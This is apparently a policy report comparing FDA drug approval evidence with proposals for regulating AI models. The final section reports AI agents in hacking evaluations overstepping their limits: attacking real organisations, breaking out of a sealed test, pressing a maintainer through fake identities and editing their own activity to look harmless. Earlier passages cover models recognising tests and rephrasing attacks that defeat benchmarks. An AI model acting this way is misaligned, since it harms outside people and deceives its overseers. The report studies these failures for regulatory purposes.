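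The projection relies on only 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs per year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman's model accounts for nearly all of that earlier fall, but it could not include everything that changed afterwards. For example, thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful even without the amendments.

A comparison with Britain helps somewhat to separate the effect of American rules from that of a worldwide shortage of good ideas, which would have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. The comparison may understate the rules' effect, because British firms also sold drugs in America and would have dropped some that weren't worth testing to American standards.

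The article leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study, so the tax figure estimates only the law's effect on the value of new drugs.

The FDA approved 45 new drugs in 2015, up from 22 in 2006 (Zuabi, Patel and Langdorf 2016, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*). So companies can develop many drugs while they are required to prove efficacy, but the market had also grown enormously, and nobody knows how many drugs there would have been without the requirement.

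*Peltzman Revisited* examines two later changes. After the government lowered barriers to generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, and the gain to consumers outweighed the estimated loss of innovation. The fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had even larger net benefits. Both results support removing some delays, but neither shows what would happen if companies didn't have to prove that their drugs work, because generic drugs copy medicines that have already passed their trials and the vaccines went through large trials.

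The advocacy text *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) draws evidence about approval rules from off-label prescribing, when a doctor uses an approved drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed. The comparison is useful because the FDA has not required proof of efficacy for those uses. However, the drugs have already passed safety tests and at least one test of efficacy, and doctors know a good deal about them. Off-label prescribing can therefore show what happens when regulators relax approval for a drug's additional uses, but it is much weaker evidence about dropping the initial approval.

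### Faster reviews after 1992

Critics in the following decades complained mostly that the FDA took too long to approve drugs it would eventually accept. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency commits to deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the act and its renewal, with most of the effect in the first five years. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the law with the whole fall.

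Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate how much consumers and companies gained from faster approval. Companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, a combined gain that they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life years. They estimated that at most about 56,000 life years were lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. To get that upper limit, they assumed that the act was to blame for every withdrawal and that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

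These life years are a conversion from dollar gains rather than a count of survivors. The totals imply a value of about $100,000 per life year and include company profits. Counting only consumers' gains at the same rate gives 70,000 to 200,000 life years. The benefits of faster review still exceed its harms, but only by a small margin at the low end.

The estimate of harm is also incomplete, because it covers only drugs that were withdrawn. Most drugs with newly discovered dangers stay on the market with a stronger warning, and some patients are harmed before the warning appears. The 56,000 figure is a high estimate of the harm from withdrawn drugs, but the total harm from faster review could be greater.

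### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before the new deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed this.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the study to more years. They could also check whether approvals had bunched at the same point in a review during the two decades before 1992, when the FDA had no such deadlines. Drugs approved just before the deadline again had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may happen because officials settle the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks too quickly when time is short.

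Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. This is a serious objection, because a drug with doubtful results is likely to use up all the review time and may also be more dangerous, in which case the analysis would wrongly attribute the drug's danger to the deadline.

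Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) later found a similar pattern in other data, covering drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. Drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. So a short review isn't a sign of danger in itself, probably because the FDA can decide quickly when the evidence is clear.

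Cohen and colleagues looked for rushed decisions unrelated to formal deadlines. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.6 percent of all approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths.

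This pattern is harder to explain by difficult drugs taking longer, because a drug's danger should have little to do with the time of year. Cohen and colleagues also found that December's drugs were no more novel than others and that companies weren't timing their applications to arrive then. They suggest that officials like to finish pending work before a break. There is no surge in approvals in September, when the FDA's budget year ends.

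Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. But the estimate relies on side-effect reports, which are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs attract more of them, and it doesn't subtract the lives that the drugs saved. If regulators are normally too strict, rushing reviews in December could even do more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody would choose to correct excessive strictness through careless reviews in December.

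### Problems that appear after approval

Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of almost 12 years. They looked for withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and safety announcements. At least one of these affected 71 drugs, or 32 percent, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. These events were more common among psychiatric drugs and among drugs given accelerated approval, a pathway that lets the FDA rely on a surrogate outcome such as tumour shrinkage.

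Only three of the 123 safety events were withdrawals. In most cases the drug was still worth having for some patients, and doctors had learned more about who should avoid it. The events therefore don't show that the FDA makes a mistake a third of the time. In *Safety Concerns Arise in Thirty-Two Percent of Drugs After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing told Pharmacy Times that the findings also show the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval, although patients have been exposed by then.

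The share of drugs with problems also depends on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 percent) that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action. But that figure includes ordinary additions to label warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out of their count. Only two of the 52 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons.

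In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs and order new studies after approval. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after this change. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken a safety action on 20.7 percent of the earlier drugs and 14.4 percent of the later ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After adjustment for the types of drug, the time to the first action did not differ significantly. Among drugs with an action in the first five years, however, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

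The last result is what we would expect from better monitoring. The number of actions is harder to interpret, because closer monitoring can raise it even as drugs become safer, just as reporting rules can raise the number of recorded AI incidents.

Evidence on the FDA's other fast routes is also hard to interpret. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from a think tank that favours innovation, discusses a study of these routes and concludes that speed need not come at the expense of safety. Doernberg and colleagues found that first safety actions came much sooner for drugs designated as breakthrough therapies, in about a tenth of the time after adjustment. They also came sooner for drugs whose reviews had taken more than 400 days. Safety actions may come sooner for breakthrough drugs because the drugs are riskier, because sicker patients take them, or because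 doctors watch them more closely.

### Which mistakes people notice

The harm is easier to see when the FDA approves a harmful drug than when it rejects or delays a useful one. Doctors can often name the victims of a harmful drug, which can lead to news coverage and congressional hearings. When patients die for lack of a useful drug, they die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. The drugs that companies never developed because of the 1962 law are even harder to notice, because patients don't know they would have taken them. Peltzman could only estimate how many such drugs there were.

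An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. Thalidomide probably strengthened this tendency, since the FDA gained credit and power after keeping the drug off the market, and regulators rarely gain either for approving a good drug six months sooner. Evidence against caution has also been poorly received. An essay on the Cato Institute's website calls the policy community's reception of studies that tried to settle whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient "exceedingly chilly".

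The user-fee deadlines made delays easier to see. Patients who die during a delay are still anonymous, but anyone can count late decisions, and Congress can cut the agency's budget over them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a missed deadline brings quick and certain punishment, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and takes years to appear. Cohen and colleagues add that agencies boast about the number of drugs they approve, and that companies and patient groups press for approval. These pressures favour approving too much. Regulators therefore tend to avoid whichever mistake people are counting at the time, and aren't always biased towards caution.

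### How strict should a trial be?

A conventional trial allows a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no benefit will pass by luck. The FDA has traditionally applied much the same standard to mild and deadly diseases. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least total harm to patients. It was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual threshold, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than usual.

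*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), measures the severity of a disease by adding its deaths to the years people live with disability from it, then dividing by the number of people who have it or died of it. A score of 1 is equivalent to death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer scores 0.05, and the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment scores 0.07.

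For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one with side effects. For a patient with prostate cancer, missing the effective drug is slightly less bad than taking the useless one.

Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs for each disease and half of them work, as the paper assumes. Each pancreatic cancer trial has 1,027 patients per group and each prostate cancer trial has 2,414, the best sizes according to the paper. The results would be:

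| Disease | Chance of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Total harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 13 | 96 | 69 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 139 | 6 | 14 |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 13 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 6 | 9 | 0.9 |

The harm score multiplies each type of mistake by its harm to a patient and adds the results. In the first row, it is 13 × 0.07 + 96 × 0.71, or about 69. The full model also includes harm during the trial, but this is the same for both thresholds when the trials are the same size.

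For pancreatic cancer, the looser threshold approves 126 more useless drugs, but it also approves 90 effective ones that the stricter threshold would reject, and it cuts total harm by four-fifths. For prostate cancer, the choice of threshold hardly matters because a trial that large produces few errors under either one.

The result for pancreatic cancer depends on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in 10 does, the same trials give a harm score of about 15 with the usual strict threshold and 18 with the loose one, so the strict one is better. The two are equal when about 12 percent of the drugs work. A loose threshold might also lower the share of drugs that work, since companies would have more reason to seek approval for weak ones, which was Kefauver's complaint about the market before 1962.

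If half the drugs are effective, side effects would have to be about seven times as severe as the average before the strict threshold did better. But some cancer drugs are very toxic, and the model assumes average severity for all of them. It also ignores the money patients and insurers would spend on ineffective drugs.

A regulator who adopted the looser standard would face the imbalance described above. More than a fifth of the pancreatic cancer drugs on the market would be useless, and journalists could write about each one. Patients helped by the 90 extra effective drugs would never know that a stricter rule would have blocked those drugs.

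The FDA has recently moved a little in this direction. It published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical-device trials in 2010 but did not do so for drugs until recently, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). A Bayesian analysis combines a trial's data with what researchers already knew to give the probability that the drug works. The FDA's draft guidance now covers using such methods for a drug trial's main conclusion about safety and effectiveness. But the first approach it proposes for setting the standard of success is to match the usual limit on the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment. A company that follows this approach would use different mathematics but give the same weight as before to approving a useless drug and to rejecting a useful one.

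### Why researchers could check these rules

Researchers could do these studies partly because a drug is a well-defined product. Every box contains the same molecule, and the FDA approves it for stated uses at stated doses. A doctor who reports a side effect can usually name the drug, and the substance is still the same ten years after approval. Peltzman could count new drugs because a commercial firm had kept a list of them since before the law changed.

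Each later stage also has public records. Companies have had to send the FDA their plans for human trials since 1962, and must now register most trials in a public database, so outsiders can see that a trial took place even if the company never publishes the results. Approval records allowed *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* to cover every new drug from 1980 to 2022. Cohen and colleagues matched 3,312 American applications with databases of side-effect reports from the United States and Europe, and found the dates of 1,890 of those applications in the FDA's approval letters.

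Finally, the important rules changed on known dates, in 1962, 1992 and 2007, and in one country at a time. Researchers could compare drugs from before and after each change, and Peltzman could compare America with Britain.

The records are much thinner for drugs that failed. Cohen and colleagues couldn't tell whether regulators made more decisions of every kind in December or only more approvals, because they couldn't find the dates of rejections.

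## Which parts of drug regulation fit AI models, and which do not?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants the United States to approve AI models the way it approves drugs. Shibu (2026) reported the proposal in October in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. According to Sky News Arabia, Hinton said that convincing the FDA that a drug is safe takes a lot of work and about $1 billion, and that AI companies should face at least as much.

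People have proposed an FDA for AI for years, often without saying which parts of the FDA they want to copy. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large technology companies, ran a 2024 project called *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. When asked whether the United States needs an FDA for AI, many of the experts who took part answered, "No, at least not in that exact form". The FDA does many separate things, and some would be much easier to borrow than others.

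### Carpenter and Ezell's four claims

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare the two fields in the most detail. Daniel Carpenter is the political scientist whose studies linked last-minute FDA approvals to later safety problems. They make four claims:

1. FDA-style regulation is approval regulation, which combines mandatory tests with a regulator's power to veto some or all of a company's development and sales.
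2. It depends on certain conditions. Regulators have to be able to identify the product and the company, measure the risks, see what the company is developing and testing, and stop unapproved activity.
3. Frontier AI does not meet all of these conditions.
4. Governments can overcome some of the obstacles by trying out lighter rules and learning from better tests.

In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter added that governments could try parts of approval regulation without committing to an entire FDA. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is good for medicine, and they don't think the obstacles make it impossible for AI.

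The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company usually wants to start selling before a regulator would let it, so the veto makes it test more than it otherwise would. The veto also makes companies care about their reputation with the regulator. The newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a rich drug company depends on its next approval. AI companies would probably feel this pressure at least as strongly, because they replace their models often.

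Carpenter and Ezell find that drug regulation fits frontier AI badly in four ways. Regulators would struggle to define the product. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. The risks may spread from one place to others. And many different actors shape an AI system before it reaches the people it affects.

### What would the regulator approve?

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, and the law defines what counts as a new drug, so a company knows when it needs permission.

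An AI model is harder to treat as a fixed product than a drug is, because its developer may update it, and customers can train it further on their own data or connect it to software that gives it new tools. Any of these changes can make the model more dangerous. Companies could hardly improve their products if every change needed approval, but if none did, the approved version would soon be one that nobody used. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator who learns of a problem with one version can't be sure which other versions have it.

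The FDA already has a way to handle medical software that changes after approval. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, describes it, drawing partly on interviews with 20 experts. A developer can submit a plan for future changes with its application, and changes within the plan then need no new approval, though a new use does. A frontier developer could similarly run a short set of tests on every update and repeat the full set whenever the results moved by more than an agreed amount. This would work for the developer's own changes but not for changes others make after downloading a model.

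When several companies contribute to an AI product, it can also be unclear who should apply for approval. In drug regulation, one company, the sponsor, submits the application and answers for it, even if someone else discovered the molecule. AI regulators could do the same, making the developer the sponsor of its model and a company that builds a medical assistant on that model the sponsor of the assistant. But the company building the assistant usually can't see how the developer trained or tested the model. The AI Now Institute therefore wants developers to document their models and training data, so that others can evaluate the products built on those models.

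**Stated use.** Because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses, it can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a sleeping pill. A general-purpose model has no stated use, so almost everything people do with one resembles off-label prescribing, except that no doctor decides whether the use is sensible. Gene editing also has many possible uses, but the FDA makes developers name one. It allows human trials of gene editing only in a few cases where other treatments are riskier or much less likely to work. Applying the same policy to AI would effectively ban general-purpose models.

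The two institutes disagree about what to do instead. AI Now thinks FDA-style review works best for finished applications, such as a program that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, because a regulator can check whether the program does that job. For general-purpose models, it thinks a regulator may never be able to list the possible harms in advance, and it suggests learning from financial regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an approval gate for the general-purpose model itself, because that is the last point before its risks spread to thousands of products.

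Which of them is right depends on the harm. A model that is good at breaking into computers has that ability before anyone builds a product with it, so a test of the model can find it. Whether a hospital program treats Black patients unfairly depends on the program and the hospital. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal allows for this by having existing regulators, such as the FDA, add their own review for high-risk uses.

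A regulator couldn't learn from either gate how much good a general-purpose model does, and AI Now sees this as a serious gap. AI policy has concentrated on safety and rarely requires companies to show that their systems work. Without that evidence, a regulator can't judge whether the benefits justify the risks. Evidence of benefit would also help the regulator estimate the loss from delay (C in the decision rule p × H > C) instead of guessing it.

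Dose limits work for drugs because harm generally rises with the amount taken, a doctor or pharmacist controls the supply, and most of the effects are confined to the patient.

AI use has no quantity comparable to a drug's dose. A regulator could reduce some risks by limiting the number of users, the tools a model can reach or the time it works unattended. But one user might do enormous damage with a single good answer, while a million others harm nobody. Limits on access may be wise, but regulators can't base them on a curve relating the amount of use to the amount of harm.

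### What would a trial measure?

An endpoint is the result a trial is designed to measure, such as the share of patients who have a heart attack. The FDA and the company agree on it before the trial starts. They can agree because doctors know most of what can go wrong and how to measure it. For instance, many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades working out how to detect liver damage and estimate how often it occurs.

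Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators can do the same. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations where people can list the possible events but can't say how likely they are. AI may be worse, because nobody has imagined some of the possible harms. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests for bad conditions, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teaming has the same weakness, because testers look for dangers they can think of.

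Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators against banning everything that might conceivably end the world, and point out that people would also respond to a disaster as it unfolded. But they regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, along with the difficulty of enforcement, as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that regulators should not rely on safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) at all until researchers understand much better how models work. It compares benchmarks with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers know that speed, acceleration and construction determine what happens in a crash. One test therefore covers many untested crashes. But nobody knows which features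 of a request determine a model's answer, so a safe answer to one request does not guarantee a safe answer to another, even if the two requests are almost identical.

Researchers took 160 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and wrote 20 versions of each, which asked for the same thing but differed in details such as punctuation, capitalization or the wording of the introduction. They gave all 3,200 versions to 11 models and had another model judge the answers. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percent depending on the phrasing, and one model's by as much as 20 percent. A model might refuse to help with drug smuggling when asked one way and give detailed advice when asked another.

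The models tested were fairly small, and the best models may behave more consistently. A tester can also deal with variation by trying many phrasings and reporting the range, as this experiment did. So these results alone don't show that benchmarks are useless.

Drug trials don't rely on a theory like the engineers' either, since doctors have used many effective drugs without knowing how they work. A trial's results apply to future patients because those patients take the same molecule and resemble the many people who took it in the trial. AI testers could do something similar for ordinary mistakes by drawing test questions from real use.

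Drug trials are designed to estimate an average result, which is the wrong endpoint for deliberate misuse because attackers keep trying until they find a phrasing that works. Suppose each phrasing of a dangerous request has a 5 percent chance of getting an answer. In a test that tries one phrasing per request, the model would refuse about 95 percent of the time. But if the chances are independent, an attacker who tries 20 phrasings will succeed 64 percent of the time.

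Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmarks with two sets of rules based on how people use a system. In high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, a human would have to oversee the system, and auditors would check what it did in practice. Lower-risk systems would carry clear warnings. Oversight and audits are a reasonable way to catch a model's mistakes in a hospital or court, but they do little about a person who uses a model to attack someone else, because no supervisor is present.

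### Staged exposure and registered plans

Drug trials can start small and grow because side effects appear in the participants, often quickly, so researchers can stop before the drug harms more people.

AI companies can also release a model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first. *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) describes a British proposal for medical AI that borrows the idea of learner drivers' L-plates. A commission set up by the UK medicines regulator recommended provisional approval for new systems, with full approval only after the manufacturer proves that they are safe in real use. The manufacturer would also have to keep monitoring them, because their behaviour can change.

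Staged release should work well for finding faults that ordinary users run into. It is less informative about misuse, since vetted researchers are unlikely to misuse the model. The harm may also spread beyond the early users. Someone could copy the model, or a model working on a computer network could damage systems belonging to people outside the trial, which raises separate questions of consent and protection. A small first stage still gives defenders time to prepare, which may be its main benefit for hacking risks.

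Registering drug trials in advance makes it harder for a company to run several trials and mention only the best, or to choose a more flattering endpoint once it has seen the data. Registration depends on whether outsiders can tell that a test took place. Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and patients, but an AI company can test a model a hundred times on its own computers without anyone else knowing.

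A similar rule could work for AI models. A developer could file its planned tests and pass marks with a regulator before testing begins, then report every result, including those from tests it added later. Red teamers could still follow up surprises, as long as they reported those tests as exploratory. Publishing the exact questions early would be a mistake, because they might end up in a model's training data and make its score meaningless. The regulator could keep them confidential until the test was over.

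Registration is incomplete even in medicine, where companies still fail to report many important trials. An AI register would need inspections and penalties as well as a filing system.

### Approval gates and the burden of proof

The Ada Lovelace Institute says a good approval gate comes after a regulator can identify a risk but before the risk spreads. For drugs, that point is usually the start of sales. The gate gives the FDA far more influence than a fine would, and AI Now says large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary business cost.

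The voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order lacks most of this influence. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticised the plan a month before the order, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that companies under review shouldn't help design it. The FDA, by contrast, bases its decisions on evidence from trials it requires.

An approval requirement only works if people can't easily get around it. Insurers and doctors help enforce drug approval, because insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments and doctors risk their careers by prescribing illegal ones. AI has few such intermediaries, and someone who can't get an approved model may download another from abroad. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that AI would need more international agreement than drugs do, because a harmful model in one country can affect people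 everywhere.

Training a frontier model has required huge data centres, which regulators can find, and only a few companies can afford it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a register of advanced chips, which already carry unique numbers, so that a regulator could notice a large training run that nobody had reported. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so this method will miss more capable models over time.

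Critics also object that approval would be too slow. An analyst told Sky News Arabia that a drug takes about ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, whereas an AI model goes out of date in six months. The analyst also expects only the largest companies could afford to comply. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the FDA's requirements favour large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users.

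AI regulators could require approval before release without the process taking as long as it does for drugs. The ten years it takes to bring a drug to market consist mostly of research and trials, and the FDA's own review averaged 14 months in 2002. Drug trials take years because patients have to fall ill or recover, but a model can answer thousands of test questions in a day. Tests with human participants would still take weeks or months.

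The analyst would rather make companies buy insurance against the harm they cause. Insurers would then have a reason to examine each model and charge more for dangerous ones. But insurers set prices from the probability and cost of past losses, and Carpenter and Ezell think this information is missing for the worst AI risks.

Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't sell its product if the evidence is inconclusive. An expert interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* pointed out that in AI the burden often falls on the regulator. That burden is heavy because the companies hold most of the relevant information. Hatheway adds that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

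The law could easily move the burden of proof to developers, but the proof itself is a harder problem. A drug company proves a positive claim, that patients do better with the drug, and reports the side effects it found. An AI company would have to show that its model can't or won't do certain things, which tests can rarely prove. A regulator that demanded real proof might never approve a model, while one that accepted weak tests would give official approval on little evidence.

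The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a compromise for the early years. Approval requirements would start light, but companies would have to disclose a great deal. The regulator would use what it learned to set stricter pass marks later.

### What the public gets to see

Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its decisions to approve new drugs. Its reviewers do their own calculations from the company's data and sometimes disagree with the company's conclusions. Outsiders can check both the reviewers' analysis and the company's. The published reviews also help other scientists and companies learn how drugs work, which AI Now regards as one of the FDA's most useful effects.

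Unlike drug approval, the American framework for testing AI models has secret terms. A commentary in Semafor observes that countries don't approve drugs or test cars by secret methods, and argues that testing AI this way won't inspire confidence. But it also suggests that the framework's main purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would naturally keep secret.

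Some secrecy is justified, because a full report on how a model broke into a bank's computers could serve as instructions. But this only covers the dangerous details, so the government could still publish its method, pass mark and reasons. The FDA sets a precedent with high-risk medical devices. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the agency can demand patient data and in some cases internal emails, but publishes only a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness.

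After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of side effects from doctors, companies and insurers, and searches electronic health records for patterns. AI Now finds that the FDA's power is much weaker at this stage than before approval. Companies have less reason to cooperate once they are selling a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures on 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of them.

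A patient usually knows which drug they took, but the victim of an AI-assisted fraud rarely knows which model the criminal used, if any. AI Now notes that AI often affects people who aren't its users. If an AI program rejects someone's job application, they may never learn that AI was involved, so they can't report it.

Monitoring after release could work better for AI models than for drugs in one respect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it and can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, whereas a drug company can't watch patients take its pills or change pills it has already sold. A regulator could use this advantage by requiring AI companies to search their records for misuse and report what they find, with protection for users' privacy. It would not have this advantage with models that people run on their own computers.

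### A product that can recognise a trial

A pill has the same effect in a trial as it does at home. Patients may feel or behave differently because they know they are in a study, so researchers often hide from them whether they have received the drug or a placebo. AI testers would have to hide the test from the model itself. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Researchers have since measured how often models recognise a test, and the problem is serious enough that a good score can no longer be assumed to show how a model will behave in use.

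Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or study what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. Carpenter and Ezell recommend combining several such methods and think testers may need deeper access to models than they have usually had. No FDA procedure deals with this problem, so AI regulators will have to develop their own procedures.

### Harm before release

An experimental drug that never reaches the market is unlikely to hurt anyone because it mostly goes unused, but an unreleased AI model can be dangerous as soon as it exists. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could cause damage while in use inside the company. Requiring approval only before sale would be too late to prevent these harms.

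Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval earlier, such as before a large training run, before certain changes to a trained model, or to operate a large data centre. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a milder rule: developers would notify the regulator before a large training run and share information as it proceeds. California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risk from internal use but does not require approval.

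The FDA begins regulating a drug when a company wants to market it, but some teaching hospitals now build AI models for their own doctors. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for these models. He thinks officials should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

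The table gives a judgement on each feature of drug regulation:

| Feature | Does it transfer to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defined product | With changes | Models change after approval, so the approval has to cover planned updates |
| Stated use | With changes | Applications have one, but general-purpose models do not |
| Dose | No | No amount of use reliably predicts harm |
| Measurable endpoint | With changes | Testers can measure known abilities and common mistakes, but not unimagined disasters |
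| Staged exposure | With changes | It limits early harm, but trusted users don't show what attackers will do |
| Registered trial plans | Yes | Companies could file plans now, if a rule required it and the regulator protected the questions |
| Approval gate | With changes | It has to come before risky internal use, and people can get around it more easily |
| Burden of proof on developers | With changes | Companies can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability |
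| Published reviews | Yes | Regulators can remove the dangerous details |
| Surveillance after release | With changes | Companies can watch their own servers, but victims rarely know which model was involved |

### Starting without a veto

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but it did not require approval before sale. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness. Each step also depended on progress in pharmacology and statistics, without which the FDA would have had little to base a decision on.

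Carpenter and Ezell think AI rules could develop in a similar way. Despite the faults of today's reporting requirements, regulators can learn from them how to define a model, what to ask for and which tests are informative. Countries can also learn from each other. European drug regulation started out less strict than American regulation and later moved towards it, which is a counterexample to the common fear that governments will compete for business by weakening their rules.

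Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a drawback of the gradual approach. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and its biggest advances came after disasters that killed or injured many people but left society able to respond. Society might not be able to respond after the most severe AI disasters, which is an argument for adopting strict rules before there is good evidence for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws the same lesson from the FDA's history and wants governments to act before the first disaster.

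## Who can be harmed by an AI safety test, and which research-ethics rules would protect them?

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

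AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent messages to strangers, some with harmful files. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and has found no evidence of real harm.

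Ten of the 122 runs were bad, about 8 percent, but that is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a model misbehaves in such a test, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

A week before AISI noticed the problem, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models also reached other systems, including one belonging to a customer of the company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

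The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. One fictional target shared its name with a real company, and a model took that company's login details and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another test, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security firm, and the model then broke further into the firm's systems.

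Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the count of six was too low. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed and identified a fourth incident, from January. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Irregular also told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website after mistaking it for a fictional target, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August.

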